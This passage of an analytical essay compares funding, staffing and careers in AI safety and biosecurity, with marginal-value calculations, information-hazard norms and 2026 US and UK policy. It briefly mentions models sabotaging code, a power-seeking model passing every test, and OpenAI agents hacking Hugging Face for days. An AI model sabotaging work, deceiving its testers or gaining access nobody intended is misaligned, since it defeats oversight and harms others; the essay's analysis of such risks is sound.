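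Under this system, nobody has to choose a ratio because it follows from the projects, and the last dollar does about equal good in each field. If returns are logarithmic and the two fields are equally tractable, each field should get money in proportion to its risk under the marginal-value formula. A spending ratio of 5 would then suit a funder who thinks AI is five times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. For a funder who thinks AI is 12.5 times as dangerous, as in earlier examples, that ratio makes sense only if doubling effort removes 2.5 times as large a share of biological risk as of AI risk.

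The ratio between Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grants is a poor guide to its views. It describes grants as "clearly above our bar" but does not say whether the two teams use the same bar. Berger says it chooses causes that are important, neglected and tractable, but about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024 came from donors other than Good Ventures. These donors have their own preferences, and a donor to its $104 million fund against lead poisoning, for example, has not agreed to pay for respirators. Berger says it would do these donors a disservice to treat their money as interchangeable.

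How funders divide money between present and future grants may matter more than how they divide it between AI risk and biosecurity. In early 2025 Berger was still unsure whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster on AI risks. One major consideration was whether his staff could find enough good projects. If they can, a new AI grant may use money that Good Ventures would otherwise have given years later, without reducing biosecurity funding today.

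### When staff time is the limit

Coefficient Giving now says that staff time is the main limit on its impact. If so, another $10 million would do little for either field until someone had time to find a use for it, and the fields would compete mostly for managers and experienced grantmakers. Emily Oehlsen, the organisation's president, has overseen both since March 2025, so they share some senior management. But an expert on DNA screening can't easily evaluate alignment research, and most staff probably couldn't switch fields.

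A shortage of qualified senior people also slowed AI grants before the recent growth. Berger thinks spending on technical safety was too slow in 2024, partly because he had trouble hiring them. He also blames disappointment with earlier grants, and thinks his team took too long to notice that progress in AI had made the research more useful.

A rough count of staff is consistent with the claim that staff numbers limit spending. The bulletin lists 70 full-time staff at Coefficient Giving for AI safety, and the funder's biosecurity page lists 11 people. That ratio of 6.4 is close to the ratio of the money, with about $14 million of 2026 grants per person in both fields, although the biosecurity total covers only part of the year. This doesn't prove the claim, because a funder would also hire more people for a field it had decided to give more money.

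When time is scarce, a funder cares about the good done per hour of work as well as per dollar. If a $500,000 grant and a $20 million grant each take a month to investigate, the smaller one has to do 40 times as much good per dollar to be an equally good use of that month. This favours large grants, and Coefficient Giving made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million in 2026. It has also shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator, and a $10 million grant for an institute of mathematicians working on AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation. Faster decisions probably let through more mistakes.

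A respirator stockpile should suit a funder in this position, because a few people could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one. A five-person laboratory testing glycol vapours is a worse fit, since it needs much less money but nearly as much investigation by the funder.

Coefficient Giving says it will keep rejecting many proposals, even good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. A smaller donor who can judge such projects without its help may achieve more by funding them than by giving to an organisation it already supports generously. This opportunity may not last, because Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new philanthropic money in its fields, though it doesn't know how much or when. It thinks money received now is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan.

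### When AI money leads to biosecurity money

In Open Philanthropy's grants up to 2025, Rubens found more money for AI than in the previous five years and about the same for other catastrophic risks. One would expect a similar pattern, with biosecurity grants stagnating as AI grants grew, if AI safety were taking money from biosecurity. But Rubens concluded that the extra AI money was either new or came from causes unrelated to catastrophic risks. A commenter was sceptical because several well-known organisations that study catastrophic risks more broadly had shrunk. Rubens didn't count grants from other funders, which may explain some of the difference.

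Since then, biosecurity grants have grown about as fast as AI grants. This is good evidence that Coefficient Giving has not moved a large amount of money from one field to the other, though its biosecurity grants might have grown even faster if it had not also been funding AI work.

Worry about AI is also one reason biosecurity funding has grown. Coefficient Giving named AI-assisted attackers and harmful AI systems among its reasons to "spend more and spend faster" when its biosecurity team invited proposals in spring 2026. The team expected to give more than $100 million that year and had passed $150 million by September. The OpenAI Foundation also came to biosecurity through its concern about AI. Zaremba's plans include protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and other defences that work against any pathogen.

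AI safety grants can pay for biosecurity research directly. In 2024, Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team spent roughly $25 million on better tests of AI agents. Governments and AI companies already use some of these tests to check whether models could help someone start a pandemic.

A donor worried about AI has an obvious reason to pay for defences against pathogens, while one worried about pandemics has less reason to pay for research on whether AI systems deceive people. Some of biosecurity's new funding therefore depends on continued concern about AI. Biosecurity could lose that money if donors came to think that AI systems were safe or did little to help attackers, even if the danger from mirror bacteria and laboratory accidents had not changed.

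## Careers, hiring and secrecy about dangerous knowledge

People choosing between careers in biosecurity and AI safety have to consider how good they would be at each, because someone who would be excellent in one field may be mediocre in the other. Funders can mostly ignore their own fit, since the effect of a donation doesn't depend on who gives it. 80,000 Hours considers AI the more pressing problem but says biosecurity could be the better choice for someone who has a biology background or finds the work much more motivating.

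### How much personal fit matters

The formula for the next dollar also applies to the next recruit if S is the number of people already in the field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 1,100 full-time workers in AI safety. In 2026 Chris Bakerlee of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team counted about 160 people working full-time on existential biological risk, in *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk*. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that AI risk is 25% and biological risk is 2%, and that doubling either workforce would remove 5% of the risk it works on. A typical recruit then removes about 0.0016 percentage points of risk in AI safety and 0.0009 in biosecurity. The AI recruit removes only about 1.8 times as much risk, even though AI risk is 12.5 times as large.

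The next step is to multiply by how good a particular person would be at the work compared with a typical recruit. The fit scores in the table are invented. One unit of good is the amount a typical biosecurity recruit does.

| Person | Fit for AI safety | Fit for biosecurity | Good done in AI safety | Good done in biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical recruit | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Mechanical engineer | 0.5 | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |
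| Machine-learning researcher | 3 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The engineer does more than three times as much good in biosecurity, and the researcher does 11 times as much in AI safety. On these numbers, anyone who would be more than 1.8 times as good at biosecurity should choose it. Differences that large seem plausible for people with ten years of experience, but are less likely for students, who can still train for either field.

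The value of taking a job also depends on who would do it otherwise. If an AI safety job would go to a runner-up who is 80% as good, the typical recruit adds about 0.36 units by taking it, plus whatever the runner-up achieves elsewhere. A recruit who takes a biosecurity job that would otherwise stay empty adds the full unit. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that candidates often assume he has a second choice, when he knows of only one person who could do the job. He was recruiting at the time, but the field is small enough that his claim is believable.

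The headcounts are rough. The AI figure adds up intuitive guesses for each organisation, based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. About 600 people do technical work, a number growing by 21% a year, and 500 work in areas such as policy and advocacy, growing by about 30%. One commenter noticed that the estimates for past years keep rising and suggested that the true technical count might be 50–100% higher. With that correction and a year of growth, AI safety would have about 1,700 to 2,100 people in 2026, and a typical recruit would do about as much good in either field. Counting part of the public-health workforce as biosecurity would shift the comparison back towards AI.

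### Who is hiring

Many of the open jobs in biosecurity are for people who can build things or run organisations. In 2025 Snyder-Beattie wanted a permanent chief executive for the respirator project, which had about three full-time staff, and people with experience in manufacturing and product design. He also wanted someone to work full-time on the supply of glycols. Half of his team had no biology background, and he had studied economics. The main exception was medical countermeasures, where he agreed that subject expertise would help.

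Bakerlee's projects include designing a particle sensor that can be worn inside a respirator and costs less than $1 to stockpile. He also wants instructions for turning household materials into a respirator that cuts exposure to particles 1,000-fold for four hours. His colleagues have tried sealing rooms with tape and towels and got about a 30-fold reduction, well short of their target, which is also 1,000-fold. This is work for mechanical engineers and materials scientists, two of the groups Cotra encouraged to consider switching. Bakerlee says the scarcest people are those with the judgement and drive to take responsibility for a whole project, whatever their credentials.

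Coefficient Giving's grantmakers' duties can include headhunting founders, according to one of its job pages, and it has launched an incubator for new leaders. It also pays for career transitions, and Snyder-Beattie says some of the top people in the field entered it that way. Founders could respond to its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals with an expression of interest of up to 500 words.

*Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* describes another new route, a 2026 programme for at least 20 people. It estimates that perhaps fewer than 30 people work on defences for when prevention fails. If there are 30 and all 20 fellows stay, the next recruit to that work will be worth 40% less than before. Biosecurity's advantage for newcomers could therefore shrink quickly.

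The two fields compete directly for generalists. In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving set out to hire at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists for five teams, only one of which works solely on biosecurity. Applicants could apply to all five teams with one form, and most of the roles didn't require deep technical expertise. On average, each Coefficient Giving grantmaker is responsible for more than $10 million a year in grants.

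Coefficient Giving advertised a job in the division that covers both fields with a salary of $151,800 to $189,000, so choosing biosecurity need not mean earning less there. There seems to be no published comparison of pay across the two fields, and AI companies may well pay more than non-profits in either field.

### Whether AI draws people away

AI also gets more of the career advice. Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, on 20 March 2025, that 80,000 Hours would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. It now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and wanted to influence laws and norms before they became fixed.

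In the version on its own site, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 80,000 Hours said it would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI and would set a higher bar for listing such jobs. It would keep its existing articles and continue to advise on biosecurity where AI affects it. It accepted that other areas would become more neglected and suggested that someone could start a careers service for biosecurity.

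In practice, 80,000 Hours kept much of its biosecurity coverage. Later in 2025 it published the long interview in which Snyder-Beattie described his vacancies, and in 2026 it updated its profile of catastrophic pandemics. Work on biology that has little to do with AI, such as preventing laboratory accidents, has probably lost more.

*AIxBio looks pretty bad* argues that too many people who care about global catastrophes have moved into AI, where the work has higher status and builds more valuable experience. One commenter replies that AI also pays much better and is exciting, and admits that such things influenced their own choices.

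Some people have moved the other way, from AI safety to biosecurity. The respirator project's interim chief executive in 2025 had trained as a mechanical engineer, then worked in AI safety and briefly run METR. The biodefence fellowship's organisers present their work as part of AI safety, a hedge in case AI helps to cause a pandemic. This framing could attract people who would not otherwise have considered biology.

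In 2025 Snyder-Beattie put the biosecurity headcount at fewer than 100, and in 2026 Bakerlee put it at about 160. These figures don't show the field shrinking, though they probably rest on different definitions. AI safety likely gets most newcomers who could work in either field, since it has many more employers, but some of these newcomers later move to biosecurity. There seems to be no survey of what they would have done otherwise, so it is unclear whether biosecurity gains or loses people overall.

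### Information hazards and the norms around them

Secrecy about information hazards also makes it harder to recruit people into biosecurity. An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. One example is the finding that an altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, because both vaccine researchers and potential attackers could learn about a weakness from it.

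People who work on the worst biological risks hold back details. Some avoid inventing attacks and study defences or general trends instead. The forum post *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, subtitled *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, cites the need-to-know rule of Britain's Ministry of Defence, under which people see classified information only if their task requires it.

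Researchers also have a good reason to consult each other before publishing. Suppose ten people know of a dangerous idea, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to share. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

This is known as the unilateralist's curse, which Gregory Lewis discussed in a 2019 article about the synthesis of horsepox. But giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If each of the ten has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless and useful idea, there is a 65% chance that at least one will block it.

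The forum post addresses this second kind of error. It says that unclear rules make people reluctant to talk, and that this reluctance is self-reinforcing. It proposes a manual, a hotline that newcomers could text to ask whether something is hazardous, and a moderated online forum with controlled access. The post calls an existing guide to discussing hazardous information a good start, but that guide is meant for reading groups and does not cover blogs, social media or conversations with chatbots.

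Specialists disagree about how much information to share. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, three of the ten experts call for more openness, one of them because they think secrecy makes problems harder to solve. Another expert wants people to handle information sensitively to avoid damaging diplomacy.

AI safety researchers publish much more of their reasoning than biosecurity researchers do. Carlsmith gave a probability for every premise of his argument about power-seeking AI, and Anthropic has published cases of models sabotaging code. They can be more open partly because a terrorist could do little with a description of how an AI system might deceive its developers, and few organisations can train the most capable models. But companies keep the weights of many models secret and limit what they say about tests of models' dangerous biological capabilities.

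The two sets of norms conflict most over AI tools for biology. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* points out that anyone can download many of these models and that users commonly retrain them. Developers could leave data on dangerous viruses out of the training data. But this would achieve little if a model can learn the same abilities from data on distantly related organisms, and researchers don't yet know to what extent models can do this.

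### What secrecy costs the comparison

Few people would tell Thorstad what the biological threat was, so he began by surveying reasons for doubt instead. Williams reports tournament results with two median estimates of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens, one a hundred times the other. Readers have no written reasons for either. Openness might not have settled the disagreement, since participants argued about AI for months without agreeing, but anyone can read and judge the arguments about AI.

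Mirror bacteria are the main biological threat that specialists have described in public detail, but at 0.25% they would make up at most a quarter of Snyder-Beattie's 1–3% estimate. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) found similar gaps in research on how AI affects biological risk, and describes much of that research as speculative or limited in its methods and transparency. Later studies, such as Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, are much easier to check, but they measure help with laboratory tasks and provide little evidence about extinction.

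An outsider has to decide how far to trust the specialists. Suppose the specialists put the risk at 2%, while the outsider would otherwise use the roughly 0.02% a century implied by Millett and Snyder-Beattie's published model. The outsider can average the two estimates, weighted by the chance that the specialists are right. The last column uses the original headcounts of 1,100 and 160 and an AI risk of 25%.

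| Weight on the specialists | Biological risk | AI-to-biology ratio | How many times better at biosecurity a person must be to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8% | 14 | 2 |
| 50% | 1.0% | 25 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 115 | 17 |

Whether to choose biosecurity depends heavily on trust in the specialists, and outsiders have little to base that trust on. Someone who mostly trusts them needs only a moderate advantage in biosecurity to prefer it, while those who mostly distrust them should almost never choose it.

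Agreement among the specialists is weaker evidence than it seems. Cotra's and Hazell's opinions mostly derive from Snyder-Beattie's, so the three are not independent. The people who write about secrecy are often the ones who estimate the risk. Lewis, Millett, Snyder-Beattie and two colleagues wrote *Information hazards in biotechnology* (2019), which 80,000 Hours lists among the field's classic papers. This overlap is natural in such a small field and is no sign of bad faith, but it leaves few independent people who could check both the estimates and the reasons for withholding the evidence.

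Secrecy also makes it harder for the field to recruit people. One organiser of an effective altruism group found that biologists and engineers who might have been good at the work dismissed biosecurity because nobody could show them a credible threat. A commenter on *AIxBio looks pretty bad* says worries about information hazards have "smothered a lot of talent development".

### Why the cost may be worth paying

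Nobody can withdraw a method for making a weapon once it is public, and AI could make published methods easier to follow. The benefit of persuading more outsiders is small compared with this danger. Suppose publishing a detailed threat model would bring ten more people into biosecurity, each of whom would reduce the risk by 0.0009 percentage points. Together they would reduce it by about 0.009 points. If publication also made a biological catastrophe 0.5% more likely, the risk would rise from 2% to 2.01%, which would cancel the gain.

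The case for publishing a warning is stronger when the people who need it are the ones who could cause the catastrophe. Most of the scientists who had wanted to build mirror bacteria turned against the idea after considering the risks and talking with other scientists, and many then helped write the public warning. The warning gave other researchers a reason not to start such work. It also alerted potential attackers to the danger, but making the bacteria would still cost far more than any known terrorist group has spent on biological weapons.

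Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to estimating the risk than to choosing among defences. An engineer can test a respirator without seeing a threat model, but can't judge without one how likely people are to need it. The choice between biosecurity and AI safety depends on that likelihood.

Researchers can sometimes publish the structure of an estimate without the dangerous details. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* divides the risk into six parameters, which cover how many people have the resources and intent to attack, how often they succeed, whether an attack becomes an epidemic and how many people die. The evidence comes from past attacks, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and expert interviews. A sceptic can dispute one parameter and see how much the result changes, which isn't possible with a bare estimate of 1–3%. But the model covers epidemics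 caused by terrorists, so comparing its result with an estimate of existential risk from AI would require at least one more step, from a deadly epidemic to extinction or permanent collapse.

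## Organisations that now work on both risks

Since 2023, biosecurity organisations have started testing AI models, and AI companies have started funding defences against disease. Their work overlaps most on the danger that people will use AI to make a pathogen. One job or grant can now serve both causes, but mainly when it addresses this shared danger.

### Biosecurity groups that took up AI

SecureBio worked on physical defences before it became known for testing AI. It led a review of the safety of far-UVC lamps in 2022, and by early 2025 it had built the Virology Capabilities Test. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy's AI programme gave it $37,000 to find out how groups of experts do on that test, according to Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*. Its researchers also worked on measuring how much chatbots help novices with computer-based biology.

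The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, works on policy. Richard Moulange, its AI–biosecurity policy manager, has a doctorate in machine learning for biological data and contributes to the International AI Safety Report. He told 80,000 Hours that the centre and others had identified tacit knowledge and the ability to work out why an experiment failed as two especially important barriers to making biological weapons. SecureBio's test measures both, and Moulange worries that experts who don't know its results give governments outdated advice.

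RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology studies how to stop people from using AI to make weapons. Its director, Sella Nevo, told Hindustan Times that nobody knows how fast AI's biological abilities will advance, but that there is still time to build preventive measures. RAND also studies physical defences such as protective equipment.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works to reduce the threat from nuclear and biological weapons, runs a forum on AI and biology. Its biology staff also campaign for stricter checks on DNA orders, which would work whether or not the buyer had used AI.

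Britain and the United States founded their AI safety institutes in 2023 and have since renamed them. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When the UK government announced the new name in early 2025, it said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, rather than on bias or freedom of speech, and would work with the national security community. OpenAI lists both institutes among the outside experts it has worked with on biosecurity.

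### AI companies and funders that took up biology

AI companies first needed biologists to find out whether their models were dangerous. OpenAI began treating its models as highly capable in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent with extra safeguards. It has since hired Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, who led the study of novices on computer-based tasks. Google DeepMind also has biosecurity experts.

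OpenAI now also offers its models to people who work on biodefence. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme, launched in May, that gives approved developers free use of the model and help with launching their tools. American and allied government agencies can apply separately. OpenAI vets each organisation, monitors how people use the model and can withdraw access.

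The company describes three partners in some detail:

- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining whether AI can help it choose better candidate drugs and vaccines, and connect computer simulations to laboratory results.
- Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen altered enzymes faster, for treatments and for studying new threats.
- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations wants to develop vaccines within 100 days of identifying a disease, and is working on the current Ebola outbreak.

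OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026) sets out a five-part strategy: giving defenders access to AI, speeding up vaccines and drugs, detecting outbreaks earlier, preparing for emergencies, and measuring AI's harms and benefits. OpenAI says people should judge the work by results such as earlier warnings and more effective countermeasures. But the document contains no budget, deadlines or numerical targets, so it will be hard to tell whether the company has kept its promises.

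The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the open letter on DNA screening, which appeared on the same day as that strategy, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A screening law would cost AI developers little, because companies that make DNA would bear most of the expense. But DNA manufacturers signed too, which suggests that the AI companies were not simply passing the problem to another industry.

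Funders have also put AI safety and biosecurity under shared leadership. Emily Oehlsen, who previously ran Coefficient Giving's work on global health and farm animals, took charge of its work on both risks in March 2025. Coefficient Giving still has a separate biosecurity team, though, and Project Tailwind, its new effort to find and fund founders, is only for AI safety. In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation put Wojciech Zaremba in charge of both biosecurity and the safety of AI models, as Taylor announced.

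### American policy in late 2026

The American government linked AI to DNA screening early. Its April 2024 screening framework came from President Biden's executive order on AI, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*. President Trump's 2025 order requiring a replacement was about biological research, not AI.

The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding must buy DNA, and the machines that print it, from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will verify the suppliers' screening software. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover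 privately funded laboratories or individuals.

Congress could extend the rules to all gene synthesis companies. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would require them to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has its own bill, and in mid-November the Nuclear Threat Initiative was asking Congress to combine the two and pass the result early in 2027. It also wants the government to test screening software against AI-designed sequences, where Microsoft's researchers found a weakness.

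Other American measures are looser:

- **Research funding.** In July 2026 the administration stopped federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that researchers may still use AI to design new biological agents on a computer, unless a partner the government distrusts is involved. The policy applies once they plan to make a dangerous design. A group of officials from several agencies will monitor AI in biology.
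- **Testing before release.** In June, Trump asked AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In September, the rules for these tests were still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how thoroughly officials check for help with biological weapons.
- **The White House Accord.** On 29 September, six technology companies promised to monitor their models for biological, chemical and cybersecurity dangers. They also agreed to outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) calls the agreement voluntary. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in early February 2027.

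DNA screening is the most developed of these measures because it has penalties and a timetable. The measures are weakest on design work, because a rule that applies only once someone plans to make a pathogen does little about a dangerous design that someone has already published. But banning this computer work would be hard to enforce and would also stop much useful research.

### Britain's new laboratory

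In October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which it calls the first organisation of its kind in the world. The lab will be an independent non-profit. It will begin by using AI to detect threats earlier and to speed up vaccines and treatments, according to the government's description in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

The government is putting in £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Two thirds of the announced total could therefore come from AI companies, none of it as cash. The value of the credits depends on whether the lab can use them all.

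The partners could have a conflict of interest, because the lab gives them good publicity and may come to depend on their models. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to advise the prime minister on AI, praising the government's foresight. The danger would be greater if the lab had to judge the companies' models, but that job remains with the AI Security Institute, which is getting another £120 million, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

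The government is also spending £65 million on surveillance and countermeasures, which brings its biosecurity package to £165 million. This is small compared with its existing plans. The *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a government progress report from July, lists more than £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres and around £1 billion for pandemic preparedness. It also lists defences against AI-assisted threats as a priority for the coming year.

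### When one grant serves both causes

SecureBio's $37,000 grant funded a comparison between AI models and teams of virologists that both AI researchers and biosecurity specialists could use. Joint work like this can be good value, because if each field had paid for its own study, the second would have added little.

A grant that serves both causes does not do twice as much good. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that the risk of AI takeover is 25% and the risk from people using AI to make pathogens is 1%. A grant that removes 1% of the misuse risk lowers the total risk by 0.01 percentage points, whichever team pays for it. A grant against takeover would do the same by removing 0.04% of the takeover risk. A donor should therefore compare a joint project with the best projects in each field, and not give it extra credit for belonging to both.

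Concern about AI has also brought biosecurity more attention from governments. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that fear of AI-enabled attacks has led the administration to revive work it had cut. But its 2027 budget request would still cut funding for several of the main health agencies.

The AI companies' support may have helped change the law, but this is harder to show. The White House issued its DNA policy five months after the open letter, but officials had been under orders to write one since May 2025. Cotton introduced his bill four months before the letter.

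### Whether physical defences lose out

Working with AI companies could lead biosecurity groups to spend their time testing and restricting models instead of preparing masks and filters. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) makes the related complaint that people talk a lot about how AI threatens biosecurity and should talk at least as much about how it can help. This is an opinion, and the OpenAI programme and the British lab already partly address it.

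Neither of those two projects is mainly about restricting models, but they suggest a different problem because both concentrate on vaccines, drugs and detection, where AI is most obviously useful. OpenAI's strategy mentions respirators and clean air, and its *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites applications for work on defences other than medicines. But the three partners the program describes work mostly on medicines and related biology. Free use of a model could help an engineer design a better mask, but manufacturing 30 million of them would need separate funding.

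If Andrew Snyder-Beattie is right that AI speeds up research more than manufacturing, physical shortages will limit the benefit in the areas where AI companies are offering the most help.

There is little sign so far that money has left physical defences. Coefficient Giving's growing biosecurity budget still pays for research on protecting buildings, Zaremba plans to fund protective equipment, and RAND studies both AI and protective equipment. These examples don't show what would have happened without the interest in AI, and specialists' time may be harder to replace than money. So few people work on the worst biological risks that losing even ten of them to model testing would be serious.

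### Whether misuse crowds out takeover

People who worry most about AI takeover have reason to be wary of organisations that work on both risks. Officials can easily imagine a biological attack and already have agencies to deal with one. Researchers can test a model on hundreds of virology questions and count the right answers, while a model that planned to seize power might pass every test. An institute that wanted clear results could therefore drift towards biology without deciding that takeover mattered less.

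There is only weak evidence that biosecurity has grown at the expense of work on AI takeover, and at Coefficient Giving, at least, it has not. The funder's recent grants to Resolution and Redwood Research, for making AI systems trustworthy or controlling those that aren't, together exceed the total it reports for all its biosecurity grants in 2026, although Redwood's grant covers two years.

The picture is less clear for governments. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes research on both alignment and misuse, but there seems to be no public breakdown of how it will divide the extra £120 million. In the White House Accord, companies made promises about biological and chemical threats, and also promised to stop their models from hacking or gaining access that nobody intended. The promise about hacking and access is closer to the problem of control than to ordinary misuse.

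Events have also kept attention on the problem of controlling AI. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Redwood's chief scientist helped to investigate. Such incidents make it harder for officials to treat AI only as a tool that criminals might use, even if officials have better tests for biological risks.

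## How the answer depends on the estimates and on doubts about AI

Even if AI risk is 12.5 times as large as biological risk, the next dollar can do almost as much good in biosecurity. Take risks of 25% and 2%, as in earlier examples, and the budgets of the largest funder that works on both. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety during the year, and had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity so far. By the formula for the next dollar, R · k / (S · ln 2), the two fields are level when

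k for biosecurity / k for AI safety = (25 / 2) × (150 / 1,000) ≈ 1.9.

Biosecurity is therefore the better choice only if doubling its budget removes a share of engineered-pandemic risk at least 1.9 times as large as the share of AI risk removed by doubling the AI safety budget. If a doubling removed 5% of the risk in each field, an extra $10 million would lower existential risk by about 0.018 percentage points when spent on AI safety and 0.010 when spent on biosecurity. The break-even ratio of 1.9 rises to 2.8 if biosecurity grants reach $225 million by December.

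The formula assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that every doubling of resources achieves about the same amount. Cotton-Barratt derives this for a field with roughly equal numbers of problems at each level of difficulty, where solving problems that are ten times harder takes ten times the resources and yields about the same total benefit. If returns in both fields grew with the square root of resources, biosecurity would have to be about 4.8 times as tractable as AI safety at any given budget, instead of 1.9 times.

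### Other estimates and wider budgets

The forecasts in *AI safety funder bulletin* bring the 2026 total for AI safety to about $1.8 billion once other funders are included. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* estimates that biosecurity receives about $1 billion a year from philanthropists, mostly large health funders such as the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation, and that about 4% of this goes to the worst cases. It also guesses that effective altruist donors supply over 80% of that 4%. If Coefficient Giving's $225 million is 80% of current spending on the worst cases, the total for those cases is about $280 million.

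This figure is rough because the estimate took at most 40 hours of work in early 2024, and new donors have arrived since. For example, the OpenAI Foundation is paying for an attempt to speed up pathogen detection, according to SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning*. Adding 1% of the world's $130 billion in outbreak spending brings the biosecurity total to about $1.6 billion.

The table gives the break-even ratio for several pairs of risk estimates. Hadshar and Williams list two estimates from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts: 1.9% for extinction from AI and 0.17% for a biological event that kills over 95% of people.

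| Risk estimates | AI-to-biology ratio | Coefficient Giving only ($1 billion and $150 million) | All philanthropy ($1.8 billion and $280 million) | With 1% of outbreak spending ($1.8 billion and $1.6 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, or the 2022 tournament's experts | 3 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 2.7 |
| Metaculus | 11 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| 25% and 2% | 12.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 11 |
| 2022 superforecasters | 38 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 34 |

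With Ord's estimates and only philanthropic money counted, biosecurity comes out ahead even if doubling its budget removes half as large a share of its risk as doubling the AI safety budget does. With the superforecasters' estimates, it has to remove nearly six times as large a share. Adding other philanthropists' money changes little, because it increases both budgets by similar proportions. Counting 1% of government and other mainstream money raises every ratio about sixfold. However, the last column is biased against biosecurity because it leaves out what AI companies spend on safety.

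### Which input moves the answer most

The next table starts from the ratio of 1.9 and changes one input at a time. Each risk ranges from the lowest to the highest published estimate of extinction or existential catastrophe, excluding Fodor's.

| Input changed | Range | Break-even ratio | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety spending | $1 billion to $1.8 billion | 1.9 to 1.0 | 1.8 |
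| Biosecurity spending | $150 million to $1.6 billion | 1.9 to 20 | 11 |
| Both risks, each pair from one source | Ord to superforecasters | 0.45 to 5.7 | 13 |
| AI risk alone | 0.38% to 30% | 0.03 to 2.3 | 79 |
| Biological risk alone | 0.01% to 3.3% | 375 to 1.1 | 330 |

The answer depends most on the probability of a biological catastrophe. But the last two rows exaggerate the range because they combine one forecaster's view of AI with another's view of biology. When both estimates come from the same source, the choice of source affects the answer about as much as whether mainstream spending is counted. More forecasting may not narrow the range soon. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* finds none of the combined forecasts reliable, partly because nobody has good data on how well people forecast over long periods.

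The table leaves out tractability because the ratio has to be compared with it, and nobody has measured it in either field. For biosecurity, the four pillars plan gives a rough idea. Spread over two and a quarter years, its $1 billion would roughly quadruple a yearly budget of $150 million, which is two doublings. If the plan halved the risk, each doubling would remove 25% of today's risk, and biosecurity would be the better choice unless doubling the AI safety budget removed more than 13% of AI risk. If the plan removed only a tenth of the risk, that threshold would fall to 2.7%. Both cases are believable, so a donor who accepts the risk estimates of 25% and 2% could reasonably choose either field.

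### Whether biosecurity is the safer choice under doubt

Some people argue that anyone unsure about AI risk should choose biosecurity because it does not depend on a contested theory about how future machines will behave. The argument has four premises:

1. The evidence for biological risk is stronger than the evidence for AI risk.
2. Doubts about AI lower the estimate of AI risk but leave the estimate of biological risk alone.
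3. The doubts are large enough to make up for AI's higher starting estimate.
4. If fears of extinction turn out to be wrong, biosecurity will still have saved lives.

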